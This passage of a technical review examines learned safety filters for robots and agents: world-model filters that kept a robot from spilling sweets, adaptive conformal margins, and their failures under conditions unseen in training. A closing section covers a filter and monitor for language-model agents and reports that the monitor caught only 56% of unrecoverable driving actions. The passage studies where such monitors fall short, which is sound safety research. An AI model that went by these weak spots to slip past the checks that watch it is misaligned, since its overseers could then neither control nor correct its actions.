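The first test used a simulated car with three state variables, for which the exact answer could also be computed on a grid. Working from images, the filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of states safe and 2.1% unsafe. The learned policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where the exact policy avoids it. A network that received the car's true state avoided it from 246.

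In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would not have worked. In one example, the labelled images showed a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function flagged it at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the proportion in which a block toppled from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A competing filter that estimated the probability of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. Making the threshold stricter reduced the proportion of trials in which blocks fell from 28% to 22%, but the arm then left the task unfinished in 70%.

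The filter for the real bag of Skittles was trained on 1,300 recordings, 1,000 of them of random movements. The nominal controller had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it had never had to avoid spilling. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it, so the filter did not hinder it.

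The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These bags are stiffer, and the world model had no data on how they move. In the car simulation, training the world model without right turns made the filter too cautious. It treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function may all contain errors.

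### Adjusting the margin to observed errors

A fixed threshold is reliable only while the network's errors stay as small as the designer expected. Conformal prediction instead sets a margin from past errors. If the margin is the 80th percentile of those errors, the next error exceeds it with a probability of about 20%. This assumes that the errors are equally likely to occur in any order, which is not true along a robot's path, where one bad prediction often follows another.

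Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a version that adapts as the system runs. The filter passes a proposed action only if its estimated value, minus a margin, is high enough. After each action, the filter receives a new image and recalculates that action's value with the discounted recursion. If the original estimate was too high by more than the margin, the step counts as a miss.

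The margin is the (1 − α_t) quantile of past errors, where α_t changes after every step. In the experiments with a target of 20%, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01, so one miss offsets four other steps. This keeps the long-run share of misses at or below 20%. If α_t starts at 0.2, the share over T steps is at most 0.2 + 17/T, which is 21.7% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 100. This bound holds for any sequence of data, including data from conditions the network was never trained on.

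Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. A miss is an error in the value estimate, which may lead to a crash. Misses can also cluster. After 80 correct steps in a row, α_t rises from 0.2 to 1 and the margin drops to zero. If the road then turns icy, up to 25 misses can follow before the margin becomes infinite and forces a switch to the safety policy.

The theorem limits misses to 20% of all steps. If the nominal controller acts in only half of those steps, up to 40% of its actions could be misses. The paper claims that the 20% limit holds for the nominal controller's steps alone, but this does not follow from the theorem.

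The first test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times per run. The table shows the average number of steps, out of about 600, in which the learned safety value was below the threshold.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed varies randomly | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering varies randomly | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
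| Both vary | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In a harder Safety Gymnasium task, the car averaged 287 unsafe steps out of 1,000 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 36 with an adaptive margin and a 20% target. But it reached about six goals per run without a filter and only about one with either filter. In both tests, the learned value function also determined which steps counted as unsafe, so the results don't show how many collisions the filter prevented.

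Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how this kind of filter can fail. In their simulation, a car entered a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The adaptive filter compares two value estimates from the same network. On the patch the estimates still agreed, so the safety margin did not grow, and the car hit the obstacle.

The method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also failed this test. It intervenes when the safety value is low or when several prediction networks disagree too much. On the patch, the networks all made similar wrong predictions.

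Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one it infers from the next image. The adaptive rule turns these distances into the radius of a ball around the next predicted state. This ball serves as an uncertainty set, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in it. In the slippery patch, the distances rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

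They also tested the method on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which would have missed the bin without a filter. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In a simulated task under changed conditions, however, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot.

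At the settings used on the real arm, the theorem for this method guarantees only that, with probability at least 75%, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus the same 17/T. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter can make them differ by intervening.

### The same filter for a language model

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the value function to agents built on language models. The state is an encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions. The input is the text the agent produces, such as a command to steer a car left or to remove an item from a shopping cart. The constraint applies to the outcome of that text. For example, the car must not hit anything, or the cart must stay within the user's budget.

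One learned filter is a small language model that estimates the safety value and supplies a replacement action. When it chose every action in a driving simulation, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a version that received the car's exact position. A filter that could only stop the agent did not raise the success rate. In a shopping task, the language-model filter kept the cart under $50 in seven of eight cases, compared with five for the same model before safety training.

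However, its monitor flagged only 56% of the driving actions from which its fallback could not recover. Training also requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many tasks for such agents don't have.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table compares four kinds of guarantee, with an example of each.

| Type | Example | What the evidence supports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
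| For every parameter in a set | Clipping filter with bounded noise | The state never leaves its limits | The true parameters and the noise stay within their bounds |
| With high probability | Clipping filter with normal noise | The chance of ever leaving the limits during the run is at most δ | The noise model is right and the parameters are in the set |
| On average over time | Huriot and colleagues | The value estimate is too high by more than the margin in at most about 20% of steps | The run is long |
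| Only measured in tests | Nakamura and colleagues | The robot spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs | New conditions resemble the tests |

High-probability guarantees differ in what the probability covers. The confidence interval that Fisac and colleagues use contains the true disturbance with 95% probability at any one state, but the probability that it does so at every state along a flight can be much lower. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses recorded data to compute an upper limit on the risk of irreversible harm. This limit holds with a chosen confidence for every controller the filter admits. For example, the risk might be at most 1% with 95% confidence, where the remaining 5% allows for misleading data.

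The average guarantee needs the fewest assumptions about the data, but it is the only one of the four that does not directly limit failures. A filter could meet its 20% target and still let the system crash in every run if each crash took only a few misjudged steps.

Testing measures real failures, but a small number of runs leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. Four spills in 15 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 55% for the true spill rate, and that interval applies only to the same robot, controller and type of bag.
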